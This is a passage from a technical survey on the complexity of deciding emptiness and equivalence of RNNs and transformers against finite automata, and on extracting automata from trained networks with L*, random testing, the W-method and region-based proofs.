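| length limit in binary | NP-hard, in NEXP | PSPACE-hard, in NEXP |
| constant number of bits | in PSPACE | PSPACE-complete from six bits |
| number of bits in unary | NP-hard, in PSPACE | PSPACE-complete |
| number of bits in binary | NP-hard, in EXPSPACE | PSPACE-hard, in EXPSPACE |

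With a fixed number of bits, the upper bounds follow as they do for ordinary RNNs. A model with L layers, d coordinates per layer and b bits per coordinate has at most 2^(Ldb) states.

The hardness results differ because a diagonal model can erase a stored value when it reads a particular symbol. Alsmann and Lange use this to evaluate formulas of linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes the order of events in a string. A typical formula requires p to hold until q does. A model that reads the string backwards can store the formula's truth value in one coordinate. It sets the value to 1 whenever q holds; otherwise, it keeps the value if p holds and sets it to 0 if p fails. Deciding whether any finite string satisfies a given LTL formula is PSPACE-complete.

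A time-invariant model multiplies its hidden vector by the same matrix at every step, so this construction does not work for it. The NP-hardness proof needs only addition. For example, if the numbers are 3, 5 and 7 and the target is 10, the input string lists which numbers to use. The model adds them and checks that the total is 10 and that no number occurs twice. Alsmann and Lange leave open whether time-invariant models are easier to check.

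### How a transformer processes a string

A transformer turns each symbol into a vector and passes the whole list of vectors through several layers. In an attention layer, each position scores every position it may use and combines their vectors according to the scores. A feedforward network then processes each position separately. As an acceptor, the transformer accepts or rejects the input based on the final vector at the last position.

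Theorems about transformers use three kinds of attention:

- Softmax attention, the kind in practical use, converts the scores into positive weights and takes a weighted average.
- Average-hard attention takes an equal average over all positions with the highest score.
- Unique hard attention copies the vector at one position with the highest score. If several positions tie, it takes either the leftmost or the rightmost.

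A transformer gets information about order from positional encodings, which are numbers that depend on a symbol's position, or from a mask, which usually restricts each position to earlier ones. Rounding makes an RNN a finite automaton, but it does not immediately do the same for a transformer, because the transformer's list of vectors grows with the string.

### Unique hard attention and very large automata

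Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that emptiness and equivalence are EXPSPACE-complete for transformers with unique hard attention. EXPSPACE is strictly larger than PSPACE, so neither problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P equals PSPACE.

The proof uses strings that contain a binary counter, such as

0000a#0001b#0010a# … #1111b#.

Each block holds a four-bit number, a letter and the mark #. Some attention layers collect the four bits before each #. Another layer gives all earlier # marks the same score and takes the rightmost, which belongs to the previous block. ReLUs then check that the number has increased by 1. The shortest accepted string has 16 blocks of six symbols each, 96 in total. With N-bit numbers there are 2^N blocks, but the transformer's size grows only polynomially with N.

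Bergsträßer and colleagues then reset the counter to 0 after its highest value, which divides the string into rows of 2^N blocks. At each #, the transformer scores every earlier # by the number of counter bits on which their blocks agree. The rightmost # with the full score of N belongs to the block directly above, in the same column of the previous row. The transformer can therefore compare every letter with its neighbour in the row and with the letter above it.

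These two comparisons are enough to check a Turing machine's computation, with each row holding the tape after one step. Because the tape can have 2^N cells, emptiness is EXPSPACE-hard.

To make the shortest accepted string even longer, Bergsträßer and colleagues choose a machine that uses 2^n tape cells as a binary counter. Counting from all 0s to all 1s takes at least 2^(2^n) steps, and each step adds a row to the string. The shortest accepted string therefore has at least 2^(2^n) symbols. If a DFA accepts at least one string, its shortest accepted string has fewer symbols than the DFA has states, so every equivalent DFA has more than 2^(2^n) states.

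| n | Cells in the machine's counter | An equivalent DFA has more states than |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 6 | 64 | 1.8 × 10^19 |
| 8 | 256 | 1.2 × 10^77 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.8 × 10^308 |

The transformer's size is polynomial in n, but a fixed-precision RNN needs at least 2^n bits of hidden state to recognise the same language, which is over a million bits for n = 20.

Extraction can therefore fail even though equivalence is decidable. For n = 8, no computer could store the correct DFA, so a fast equivalence check would not help. Every smaller DFA is wrong on some string, but testing may never find such a string. For example, the one-state DFA that rejects everything agrees with this transformer on all strings of fewer than 2^256 symbols.

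These sizes are close to the maximum. Bergsträßer and colleagues translate every transformer of this kind into an LTL formula of at most exponential size, and a standard construction turns that formula into an automaton of at most doubly exponential size. An algorithm can compare the formula with a given DFA using memory polynomial in the size of both, so comparing a transformer with a DFA takes at most exponential memory.

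The translation works even in exact arithmetic, where equivalence is undecidable for RNNs. Unique hard attention copies an existing vector instead of averaging many, so the numbers in the transformer need only polynomially many bits, however long the string is.

These transformers also recognise fewer languages than fixed-precision RNNs. They recognise exactly the star-free languages, which are those that regular expressions can describe with complements but without unlimited repetition. The set of strings with an even number of 1s is not star-free, so none of these transformers is equivalent to the two-state automaton that recognises this set.

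The doubly exponential strings depend on the rightmost tie-break, which finds the nearest matching block. If every layer attends only to earlier positions and takes the leftmost match, emptiness is in NEXP.

### Multiplying by taking averages

Average-hard and softmax attention can average over the whole string, and with enough precision this makes emptiness undecidable. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) proves this for average-hard attention without a mask. In the proof, the string describes a triangle of tiles, and each position has to find the tile in the next row. This takes powerful positional encodings, which include both the position i and the sum of all numbers up to i. The result also holds if the number of bits of precision grows logarithmically with the string's length.

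In *The Counting Power of Transformers*, Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) prove that emptiness is undecidable for both softmax and average-hard attention, even with only two attention layers and without positional encodings or a mask. Like Krob's proof for min-plus automata, theirs is a reduction from Hilbert's tenth problem, the problem of deciding whether a polynomial equation has a whole-number solution. The number of times each letter occurs in the string gives the value of one variable.

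The transformer multiplies these counts by averaging twice. Take the string aabbb, followed by an end marker, which makes six positions:

1. The first attention layer averages over all positions, with a value of 1 at each a and 0 elsewhere. Every position receives 2/6.
2. ReLUs keep this number at the three b's and replace it with 0 elsewhere.
3. The second attention layer averages again and gives 3 · (2/6)/6 = 6/36.

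The result is the product of the two counts, 2 · 3, divided by the square of the number of positions. To check whether a third letter c occurs exactly 2 · 3 times, the transformer multiplies the count of c by the count of the end marker, which is always 1. Both products have the same denominator, so they are easy to compare. Two layers are enough for any polynomial equation, because it can be rewritten as a system of equations of degree 2.

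All positions have the same score in this construction, so softmax and average-hard attention give the same fractions. This avoids the irrational numbers that make exact equality hard to analyse in sigmoid networks. The proof also works if the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the string length, but it fails with a fixed number of bits because the averages round to 0 on long strings.

Training can produce transformers that compare counts in a similar way. Sälzer and colleagues trained softmax transformers to decide whether the number of b's in a string is at most the k-th power of the number of a's, for k from 1 to 5. The networks were at least 99% accurate on strings of up to 500 letters and at least 94% accurate on strings of 501 to 1,000 letters. Training can therefore find a good approximation, but the errors on longer strings mean that these networks do not compute the comparison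 exactly.

Emptiness is undecidable even for transformers that can only compare sums of counts. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves this for masked two-layer transformers in which only the attention computation's precision grows, with the logarithm of the input length. The proof also starts from Hilbert's tenth problem. It follows that no computable function of such a transformer's size gives a safe test length.

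### Transformers with fixed precision

Emptiness is decidable for transformers with softmax or average-hard attention if every number has a fixed number of bits. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer et al.) shows that if the positional encodings repeat with some period, a transformer that accepts any string accepts one of at most exponential length. With fixed precision, attention cannot distinguish all long strings, so one can cut parts out of a long accepted string without changing the answer. The length of each cut must be a multiple of the period so that the remaining symbols keep their encodings. Emptiness is therefore in NEXP. With arbitrary encodings, it remains decidable but is NEXP-hard.

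This does not contradict the doubly exponential bound for unique hard attention, because the counters in that proof require a rule for choosing the nearest of several equally good positions, and these transformers have no such rule.

Yang and colleagues show that if two softmax transformers with a mask and no positional encodings differ, some string of at most exponential length distinguishes them, and that some pairs require strings that long. For the same kind of transformer, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, give an explicit length C such that two transformers that agree on all strings of up to C symbols agree on all strings.

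The proof turns each transformer into a finite automaton that never returns to a state after leaving it, because each symbol adds to the transformer's stored vectors and nothing removes them. If no run of this automaton passes through more than h states, then by the product construction, comparing it with a DFA of n states requires checking only strings of fewer than hn symbols.

In practice, this is still far too many strings to check. Henry and colleagues prove that any upper bound on the length of such runs must grow at least in proportion to the number of values the number format can represent. A 16-bit format has up to 65,536 values, and there are more than 2^65,536 binary strings of up to 65,536 symbols.

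### How close the theorems come to deployed transformers

| Attention and information about order | Precision | Emptiness |
|---|---|---|
| average-hard, powerful encodings | exact or about log n bits | undecidable |
| softmax or average-hard, no encodings or mask | exact or about log n bits | undecidable from two layers |
| softmax, mask | about log n bits in attention, fixed elsewhere | undecidable from two layers |
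| unique hard, mask | exact or fixed | EXPSPACE-complete |
| softmax or average-hard, periodic encodings | fixed | in NEXP |
| softmax, mask, no encodings | fixed | decidable |

Deployed transformers use softmax attention and usually round their numbers to 16 or even 8 bits, as Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) point out in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*. The last two rows are therefore the closest to these models, but neither matches exactly. The NEXP result is for transformers without a mask, whereas chatbots use one. The last row leaves out positional encodings, which most deployed models have, and Henry and colleagues also omit the normalisation steps between layers.

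Deployed transformers also have a limited context window, so equivalence only matters up to some length. Up to that length, a transformer can match automata that it could not match on all strings. For every DFA and every length n, Brösamle and Eckstein construct a low-precision softmax transformer that accepts the same strings of up to n symbols as the DFA. Its depth and width grow only with the logarithm of n. A transformer could therefore match the two-state automaton that accepts strings with an even number of 1s, on every string that fits in its context window.

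Limiting string length makes equivalence decidable for any transformer whose output an algorithm can compute, but the problem can still be hard. For the average-hard attention transformers with powerful encodings, deciding whether one accepts any string within the limit is NP-complete if the limit is written in unary and NEXP-complete if it is written in binary.

All these results assume that the transformer answers immediately after reading the string. Many deployed models first write intermediate text, known as a chain of thought, which they can use as memory. Brösamle and Eckstein show that a softmax transformer with low precision can then simulate any Turing machine for up to t steps, with depth and width that again grow only with the logarithm of t. They estimate that the 16-bit format bfloat16 is precise enough for this construction up to context lengths of about 10^38 symbols.

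## Extraction by queries: what stands in for the equivalence check

Researchers have extracted accurate automata from trained networks without solving the equivalence problem. Many of their methods build on L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns a DFA through two kinds of query. A membership query tests whether a string belongs to the target language. An equivalence query submits a proposed DFA and returns either confirmation or a counterexample, which is a string that the DFA classifies incorrectly.

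To learn the language of a trained acceptor, an extraction method can answer each membership query by running the network once. No algorithm can answer equivalence queries for all ReLU networks in exact arithmetic, so extraction methods replace these queries with a weaker test or add an assumption about the network.

### L* on the even-number task

L* keeps a table. Access strings, which lead to different states, and their one-symbol extensions label the rows. Experiments, which are strings to append, label the columns. An entry is 1 if the network accepts the row's string followed by the column's string, and 0 otherwise. Two strings with different rows must lead to different states.

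For the network that accepts strings with an even number of 1s, L* starts with the empty string as its only access string and only experiment. The network accepts the empty string and 0 but rejects 1. No access string has the same row as 1, so L* adds 1 as an access string and runs the network on 10 and 11.

| String | Network's answer | Meaning in the proposed DFA |
|---|---|---|
| empty | 1 | start state, "even" |
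| 1 | 0 | new state, "odd" |
| 0 | 1 | "even" stays "even" on 0 |
| 10 | 0 | "odd" stays "odd" on 0 |
| 11 | 1 | "odd" becomes "even" on 1 |

Every extension now has the same row as some access string, so the table defines a complete DFA. After five membership queries, L* has found the correct two-state automaton.

But the same five answers also fit the faulty three-state machine that is correct on all strings of up to two symbols. L* would propose the two-state automaton for that machine too, and an exact equivalence query would return a counterexample such as 101, which the faulty machine rejects.

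In the version of L* from the University of Oxford's *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, the learner then replaces prefixes of the counterexample with the access strings of the states they reach in the proposed DFA. The prefix 10 reaches "odd", whose access string is 1, so replacing it turns 101 into 11. The faulty machine accepts 11 but rejects 101, so 10 and 1 lead to different states, and appending 1 distinguishes them. With 10 as a third access string and 1 as a second experiment, the table describes the faulty machine exactly.

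### The guarantee and the condition it needs

If the language is regular and all answers are correct, L* halts with the smallest correct DFA. Suppose this DFA has m states, the alphabet has k symbols and no counterexample is longer than n symbols. According to the Oxford analysis, L* then needs at most m equivalence queries and about m²(1 + k) + m log₂ n membership queries. For ten states, two symbols and counterexamples of up to 1,000 symbols, that is at most ten equivalence queries and about 400 runs of the network.

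Mascherbauer and Aichernig (2026), in *A Verified Implementation of the L*-Algorithm in Lean*, used a proof checker to establish which parts of this guarantee still hold when the equivalence test is inexact. If the language is regular and every counterexample is genuine, L* still halts, and its DFA never has more states than the smallest correct one. But if the test can confirm a wrong proposal, L* may return a wrong DFA, which will have too few states.

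Their demonstration used the language of strings with an even number of a's and an even number of b's. The equivalence test used 500 random strings of ten letters. It found the counterexamples bb and bab, and L* ended with a four-state DFA. The proof that this DFA was correct relied on an already known four-state DFA for the language, not on the test. A wrong result from L* would have had fewer than four states. For a trained network, the number of states needed is usually unknown.

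Making up for missing counterexamples can take exponentially many membership queries. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, considers languages that contain a single string of n bits. Each has a DFA with n + 2 states, but without counterexamples, a learner needs 2ⁿ − 1 queries in the worst case, even if it can find out whether each proposed DFA is correct. For n = 20, learning a DFA with 22 states can take 1,048,575 queries.

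If the network's language is not regular, L* with exact answers never halts, because every DFA it proposes has a counterexample. This would happen with the ReLU network that accepts strings with as many a's as b's. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2020) reports that Mayr and Yovine therefore limit both the number of states and the length of the strings in membership queries.

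### Testing random strings

Angluin's own substitute for the equivalence query is to test strings drawn at random from a fixed distribution. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) gives the number of strings for the i-th equivalence query as

q_i = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2), rounded up.

L* halts if the network and the proposed DFA agree on every sampled string. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final DFA then disagrees with the network only on strings whose total probability is at most ε. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first equivalence query uses 369 strings, the second 439 and the tenth 993.

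If the i-th DFA that L* proposes is wrong with probability more than ε, then q_i random strings all miss its errors with probability at most (1 − ε)^q_i, which is at most δ/2^i. Adding these bounds for all i gives δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 + ⋯ = δ. The sample size q_i has to grow with i to keep the total risk at most δ however many DFAs L* proposes.

This kind of guarantee, called "probably approximately correct" (PAC), holds only for the distribution that supplies the test strings. Khmelnitsky and colleagues generate each string by stopping with a fixed probability at each step and otherwise adding a random symbol. If the stopping probability is 0.1, strings have nine symbols on average, and those with 44 or more have a total probability of 0.0097. A DFA could be wrong on all of these longer strings and still satisfy the guarantee for ε = 0.01.

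Reducing ε extends the guarantee to longer strings only slowly. Strings of 100 or more symbols have a total probability of about 0.000027 under this distribution. To rule out a DFA that is wrong on all of them, the first query needs about 139,000 strings, and this number grows exponentially with the length. Even then, the DFA may be wrong on some of these long strings.

The guarantee is more useful when the distribution is closer to the network's actual inputs. In his thesis, Marzouk adds a reference language model to the learning framework to supply strings for the learner. Marzouk and de la Higuera describe a later method by Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav for extracting a PDFA from a language model. The method samples strings from both models and provably converges in probability, but only for a relaxed notion of equivalence.

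### Comparing the DFA with a partition of the hidden states

Random testing treats the network as a black box. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) also uses the network's hidden vectors. Its method divides the space of hidden vectors into regions and treats each region as one state of a second automaton. The first vector found in a region determines whether that state accepts and where its transitions lead. The method explores this automaton and the DFA from L* in parallel.

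If the network and the DFA give different answers to a string during this search, the string is a counterexample. The search can also reach the same region by two strings that lead to different states of the DFA. The method then does the following:

1. It finds a continuation that the DFA accepts after one of the two strings and rejects after the other.
2. It runs the network on both strings with this continuation.
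3. If the network disagrees with the DFA on either, that string is a counterexample for L*.
4. Otherwise, the two hidden vectors behave differently in the network, so they belong in different regions. The method splits the region with a support vector machine, a standard classifier, and starts the search again.

The equivalence test ends when the search finishes without a conflict. Every counterexample is genuine because it is checked against the network, so every state of the extracted DFA is necessary to reproduce the network's behaviour. But Weiss and colleagues point out that agreement between the two automata does not guarantee that either is equivalent to the network.

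The faulty three-state machine shows how the test can fail. Suppose a network's hidden vectors A, B and C behave like the machine's states, and B and C lie in the same region. The search reaches B first, after the string 1, and uses it to determine the region's moves. From B, reading 0 leads to C and so stays in the region, while reading 1 leads back to A. The search never follows the moves from C, so the second automaton is the two-state automaton for even numbers of 1s. The test confirms this automaton although the network rejects 101.

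Weiss and colleagues begin with a single region, so the test could easily stop too early. To reduce this risk, they supply two possible counterexamples, one string that the network accepts and one that it rejects. They also make the first split much finer than later ones by dividing the space along the ten coordinates that differ most. In one experiment, the test still confirmed a two-state DFA that matched its network poorly.

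L* needs only the network's answers, so researchers have also used it on other architectures. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) applies it to transformers. A Moore machine is a finite automaton that outputs a symbol in each state instead of only accepting or rejecting.

### Misclassified strings in networks with perfect test scores

Weiss and colleagues first tested their method on the Tomita grammars, seven simple languages of binary strings that are a common benchmark for extraction. They trained a GRU network with two layers of 100 units on each language, and the method returned the correct DFA in under two seconds each time. They also trained 54 networks on randomly generated DFAs. Extraction recovered the target language for 36 of them within a 30-second limit.

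Further experiments used strings of letters and balanced parentheses, a language that no DFA can recognise at every nesting depth. The training sets held about 44,600 strings with up to 11 levels of nesting, and both networks classified all of them correctly. The table compares extraction with two equivalence tests, each with a time limit of 400 seconds.

| Network | Equivalence test | Agreement with the network on the training set | Nesting depth the DFA handles |
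|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | partition | 99.98% | 8 |
| GRU | random strings | 87.12% | 2 |
| LSTM | partition | 99.98% | 8 |
| LSTM | random strings | 94.19% | 3 |

With the partition test, most counterexamples led L* to add one more level of nesting to its automaton. One of the last counterexamples for the GRU was a string with unbalanced parentheses that the network accepted. Random testing did not find any such error.

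Another LSTM was trained to recognise simple email addresses over an alphabet of 38 symbols. It reached 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the partition test found that it also accepted 25.net, 5x.nem and 2hs.net, none of which contains an @. In 400 seconds, random testing found no counterexample beyond the one supplied at the start. Random strings rarely resemble addresses, with only about one in two million ending in ".net".

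Extraction did not produce a good DFA for this network. After almost three minutes, L* proposed a 134-state DFA that did little better than chance on the training set. The method was useful here for finding errors, which does not require a correct model of the whole network. Weiss and colleagues found misclassified strings in many other networks with perfect test scores.

*Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction* (2018) reports that all the recurrent networks it tested on the Tomita grammars learned to classify short strings, but only some types remained reliable on long strings chosen to expose errors.

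### Testing with a known limit on the number of states

Tests can prove exact equivalence if the network is known to behave like a DFA with at most m states. Mascherbauer and Aichernig suggest Chow's W-method, a standard technique for testing finite-state systems, as an equivalence test with a formal guarantee. Suppose the proposed DFA has n states, so the network has at most e = m − n extra ones. Each test string then has three parts:

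- an access string for one of the n states,
- any string of e + 1 symbols,
- one of the experiments from L*'s table.

In Angluin's version of L*, every suffix of an experiment is also an experiment, so if the program reads the network's answer after each symbol, the same runs also cover all shorter middle parts.

If the network and the DFA agree on all these tests, they are equivalent. The experiments show that the n access strings lead to n different states of the network. At most e other states remain, so any of them can be reached with at most e further symbols. One more symbol covers every move out of every state. The experiments then identify which DFA state corresponds to the state reached, so the two machines match move by move.

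In the even-number example, the DFA has two states and the only experiment is the empty string. If the network has no more states than the DFA, the tests are 0, 1, 10 and 11, which L* has already run. The table is therefore enough to prove the DFA correct for any network with at most two states. If the network may have one extra state, there are eight tests, including 101, the string that reveals the faulty machine.

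L*'s table has at most n experiments, so n² · k^(e+1) strings are enough for an alphabet of k symbols. Every extra state multiplies this number by k. For a DFA with five states, the numbers are as follows:

| Extra states | Tests with 2 symbols | Tests with 38 symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 950 |
| 5 | 1,600 | 7.5 × 10^10 |
| 10 | 51,200 | 6.0 × 10^18 |
| 20 | 52 million | 3.7 × 10^34 |

With a two-symbol alphabet and 20 extra states, checking every string up to the general limit of 28 symbols would take 537 million tests. The W-method needs only about a tenth as many, but the number still doubles with each extra state.

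Any method that only runs the network needs a number of tests that grows exponentially with string length in the worst case. A network that accepts only one 20-bit string gives the same answers as one that rejects everything until that string is tested. Angluin's lower bound uses the same argument.

Finding m is the harder problem. The bound from fixed precision is far too large for this test, since even a single 8-bit number allows 256 states. Justifying a smaller m requires a separate proof about the network. If m is a guess, a successful test shows only that either the DFA is correct or the network has more than m states.

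### Checking one property on the extracted DFA

A user may only need to know whether a network meets a particular requirement. Khmelnitsky and colleagues check whether every string the network accepts is also accepted by a given DFA, the specification. For a network that should recognise valid XML documents, the specification might require that a closing tag eventually follows each opening tag. The set of valid documents is not regular, but the set of strings that meet this simpler requirement is, if the set of tags is finite.

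Their method runs L* on the network and compares each proposed DFA with the specification by the product construction. There are two possible results:

- The proposed DFA accepts a string that the specification forbids. The method then runs the network on this string. If the network accepts it too, the method has found a real violation. Otherwise, the string is a counterexample that L* uses to improve the DFA.
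- The proposed DFA satisfies the specification. The method then draws random strings and looks for one that the network accepts and the DFA rejects. Such a string also goes back to L*. If there is none in the sample, the method reports that the network satisfies the property.

A reported violation is certain, because anyone can run the offending string through the network and check it. For example, the email network accepts 25.net, which disproves the property that every accepted string contains an @. A report that the network satisfies a property is only statistical. An exact answer is impossible in general, because when the specification forbids every string, the question becomes the undecidable emptiness problem.

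Khmelnitsky and colleagues compared this method with testing random strings directly against the specification, and with extracting a DFA before checking it. Their method found misclassified strings faster than either. It also often found families of errors. If a forbidden string passes through a loop in the DFA, repeating the loop gives longer strings to test on the network, and these can reveal a systematic mistake.

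For direct random testing, they give the sample size log(2/ε)/(2γ²), where ε is the permitted error and γ the permitted risk. This swaps the two parameters, since the inequality they cite requires ln(2/γ)/(2ε²), which is about 18,400 strings for ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.05. However, the test succeeds only if no string fails, so a simpler calculation shows that about 300 strings are enough for the same values.

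### Extraction studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies extend extraction to new kinds of input, but their equivalence tests are still inexact. *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) extracts register automata from classifiers for sequences of numbers, such as share prices. Register automata have finitely many states and can store a few earlier numbers for comparison. They can check, for example, whether each new peak in a price is higher than the last.

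Their method uses the classifier only by running it, so it works for both LSTMs and transformers. It learns a small automaton from labelled sequences and tests it on fresh samples. Where the automaton and the classifier agree, an exact algorithm looks for a similar sequence that the automaton labels differently. If the classifier also labels that sequence differently, the method has found a real weakness in the classifier. Otherwise, the learner revises the automaton.

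The exact algorithm handles sequences of any length in polynomial time for a fixed number of registers, but it analyses the automaton, not the classifier. If the method accepts an automaton, the result for the classifier is a PAC guarantee under a reference distribution. Hong and colleagues tested the method on artificial languages and on images of handwritten digits converted into sequences.

*Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) builds an automaton from a fixed set of execution traces, which are records of the network's runs, instead of using equivalence queries. These traces cannot rule out differences between the network and the automaton on other strings. The algorithm can handle very large or infinite alphabets, and the evaluation compares it with an existing extraction method on the Tomita grammars.

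Sadhu, Velasquez and Chen (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Routing for Reliable Reasoning on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices*, used L* to learn small DFAs that sort prompts into arithmetic, algebra, logic and word problems, so that a suitable program can solve each one. They first converted each prompt into a sequence of at most 15 symbols from an alphabet of 12, such as "number" or "operator". Phi-4-mini, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, answered the membership queries, and a set of labelled prompts replaced the equivalence query.

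The learned DFAs sorted all 100 held-out prompts correctly, as the team's earlier hand-written rules had done. If these prompts are a random sample, we can be 95% confident that the error rate on similar prompts is below about 3%. There are more than 10^16 possible sequences, so the test gives little evidence about unusual ones.

This set-up also takes membership answers from the language model and counterexamples from the labels, and the two sources may disagree. If the DFA and the language model agree on a sequence but its label differs, the sequence is returned as a counterexample even though the DFA matches the model. The proof that L* halts does not cover this case, because it assumes that the DFA and the membership answers differ on every counterexample. Using the labels helps the DFAs sort prompts correctly but does not show whether they describe the language model.

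## Networks whose equivalence to an automaton can be proved

No algorithm can check every recurrent network against a DFA, but some networks have short proofs of equivalence. For two DFAs, such a proof lists the pairs of states that the machines reach together. A network may reach infinitely many hidden vectors, so the proof groups them into regions, one for each state of the DFA. *DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, a textbook page on recurrent networks, gives the conditions:

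- The regions do not overlap.
- The initial hidden vector lies in the start state's region.
- If a symbol takes the DFA from state p to state q, the network's update for that symbol sends every vector in p's region into q's region.
- The network accepts on every vector in the region of an accepting state and rejects on every vector in the other regions.

By induction on string length, the hidden vector is then always in the region of the DFA's current state, so the network and the DFA give the same answer on every string.

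### A one-unit network for even numbers of 1s

One example is a second-order network, in which each symbol has its own weights, with a single tanh unit h that starts at 1. Reading 0 changes h to tanh(2h), and reading 1 changes it to tanh(−2h). The network accepts if h is at least 0. The region for "even" contains all values of at least 0.44, and the region for "odd" contains all values of at most −0.44. Since tanh is increasing and tanh(0.88) is about 0.706, four checks are enough to prove that the network accepts exactly the strings with an even number of 1s.

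| Current region | Symbol | Next value of h | Next region |
|---|---|---|---|
| even | 0 | at least 0.706 | even |
| even | 1 | at most −0.706 | odd |
| odd | 0 | at most −0.706 | odd |
| odd | 1 | at least 0.706 | even |

The network therefore accepts exactly the strings with an even number of 1s. The proof uses only inequalities, so it is enough to compute the values of tanh to a few digits, even though the exact values are irrational.

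Each new value lies inside its region, at least 0.266 from the boundary. The proof therefore holds even if every update has an error of up to 0.266 in any direction. Rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic are less than a millionth here, so the proof also covers the network on real hardware, regardless of the order in which a processor evaluates the operations.

Without such a margin, a proof in exact arithmetic may not hold on hardware. If the weights 2 and −2 are replaced by 1/2 and −1/2, the sign of h is still correct after every string, so the positive and negative numbers can serve as regions. But the magnitude of h roughly halves at each step. In 32-bit arithmetic, h reaches 0 after at most about 150 symbols, and the network then accepts every longer string.

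The two-unit ReLU network for the same language has no margin either. Its regions are single points, and an error in the sum of its units neither grows nor shrinks by itself. If each update added 0.01 to the sum, the network would start to reject strings of 0s after about 50 symbols.

For a language model, regions limit the prediction error but usually do not prove that the weights are equal. Without noise, the absolute value of h in the tanh network stays between 0.957 and 1. Suppose the softmax uses h as the score for the end marker and 0 as the score for each letter. Then a two-state PDFA that stops with probability 0.571 in "even" and 0.158 in "odd" differs from the network by less than 0.006 in every prediction. The network generates fewer than 1.3 letters on average, so the total variation distance between the models is below 0.014.

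Checking a proposed set of regions is easy if the network has one layer and each region is a box, with an interval for every unit, because the ends of the intervals give the smallest and largest possible weighted sums. A DFA with n states and k symbols needs nk checks, one for each pair of state and symbol. The clusters from an extraction method can suggest the boxes. But boxes are not always enough, and the PSPACE-hardness of equivalence suggests that some networks need a very large number of regions.

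### Encoding any automaton in sigmoid units

Every DFA has an equivalent network with a region proof. *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Omlin and Giles, 1996) builds a second-order sigmoid network with one unit for each of the DFA's n states and one output unit. The unit for the current state has a value near 1, and the other state units are near 0. Every non-zero weight is H or −H, where H is a chosen strength, and every bias is −H/2.

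For the even-number automaton, call the state units E and O, let s(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), and choose H = 8. The updates are then:

- on 0, E′ = s(8E − 4) and O′ = s(8O − 4);
- on 1, E′ = s(8O − 8E − 4) and O′ = s(8E − 8O − 4).

The region for "even" contains the values with E at least 0.95 and O at most 0.03, and the region for "odd" contains those with O at least 0.95 and E at most 0.03. From either region, after any symbol, the unit for the correct next state is at least s(3.36), or 0.966, and the other is at most s(−3.76), or 0.023. Both values are strictly inside the bounds of the correct region, so small errors do not build up.

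H must be large enough for this to work. If H is 4 or less, a long run of 0s moves the values of both units towards 1/2, and the output unit eventually rejects the string even though it contains no 1s. With more states, many units with small values can feed into the same unit, and their combined input can disturb it. Omlin and Giles therefore analyse the worst case, in which every state unit receives such inputs from all the others. For 100 states, their formula requires H to be above about 16.9 just to keep the small values small.

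The worst-case bound on H appears to be far higher than necessary for most automata. For a random DFA with 100 states, the network classified 1,000 random strings of 1,000 symbols without error whenever H was above 6.3. Unlike the theorem, this test does not cover all strings.

Siegelmann (1996) proves in *Recurrent Neural Networks and Finite Automata* that networks can also encode automata using any activation function with different finite limits at −∞ and +∞. A DFA with s states and m symbols needs 3sm units, so the even-number automaton needs 12. A weighted sum of three units can equal exactly 0 at −1 and 0, and exactly 1 at 1, which lets the construction track the current state. The argument relies on these exact values and does not show that small errors die out.

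### Saturation in trained networks

These constructions choose the weights so that the regions are stable, but training is not designed to produce stable regions. Omlin and Giles report that trained networks often become less accurate on longer strings because their internal states drift.

Noise during training can reduce this problem. In *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020) added a small amount of noise to the activation function. The units saturated in response, meaning their values moved to the flat ends of the function. The hidden vectors formed clusters with deterministic transitions, and the networks returned to these clusters after random disturbances. This is evidence that suitable regions exist, but proving it would require checking every vector in each region.

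In 2019, William Merrill analysed fully saturated networks by multiplying all the weights by a factor that grows without limit. The units of a simple RNN then take only the values −1 and 1, so the network becomes a finite automaton. LSTMs can still count, because their memory cells do not have to saturate.

The saturated network can behave differently from the original. With weights of 1/2 and −1/2, the one-unit network above fails on long strings in 32-bit arithmetic, but multiplying the weights by 100 makes it correct on all strings. An automaton obtained by saturating a network must therefore still be proved equivalent to the original.

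### How noise limits memory

Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks*, proved that any network that robustly computes a DFA's answers must organise its hidden vectors into regions that mimic the states of the smallest equivalent DFA. He also argued that a network with noise in its hidden state can carry out only finite-state computations.

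Casey's first proof of this second result was wrong. Maass and Orponen point out in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations* that it assumed only finitely many separate regions fit into a closed, bounded space. As a counterexample, infinitely many separate intervals fit between 0 and 1, such as those from 1/3 to 1/2, from 1/5 to 1/4, from 1/7 to 1/6 and so on. Casey published a corrected proof in *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages* (1998).

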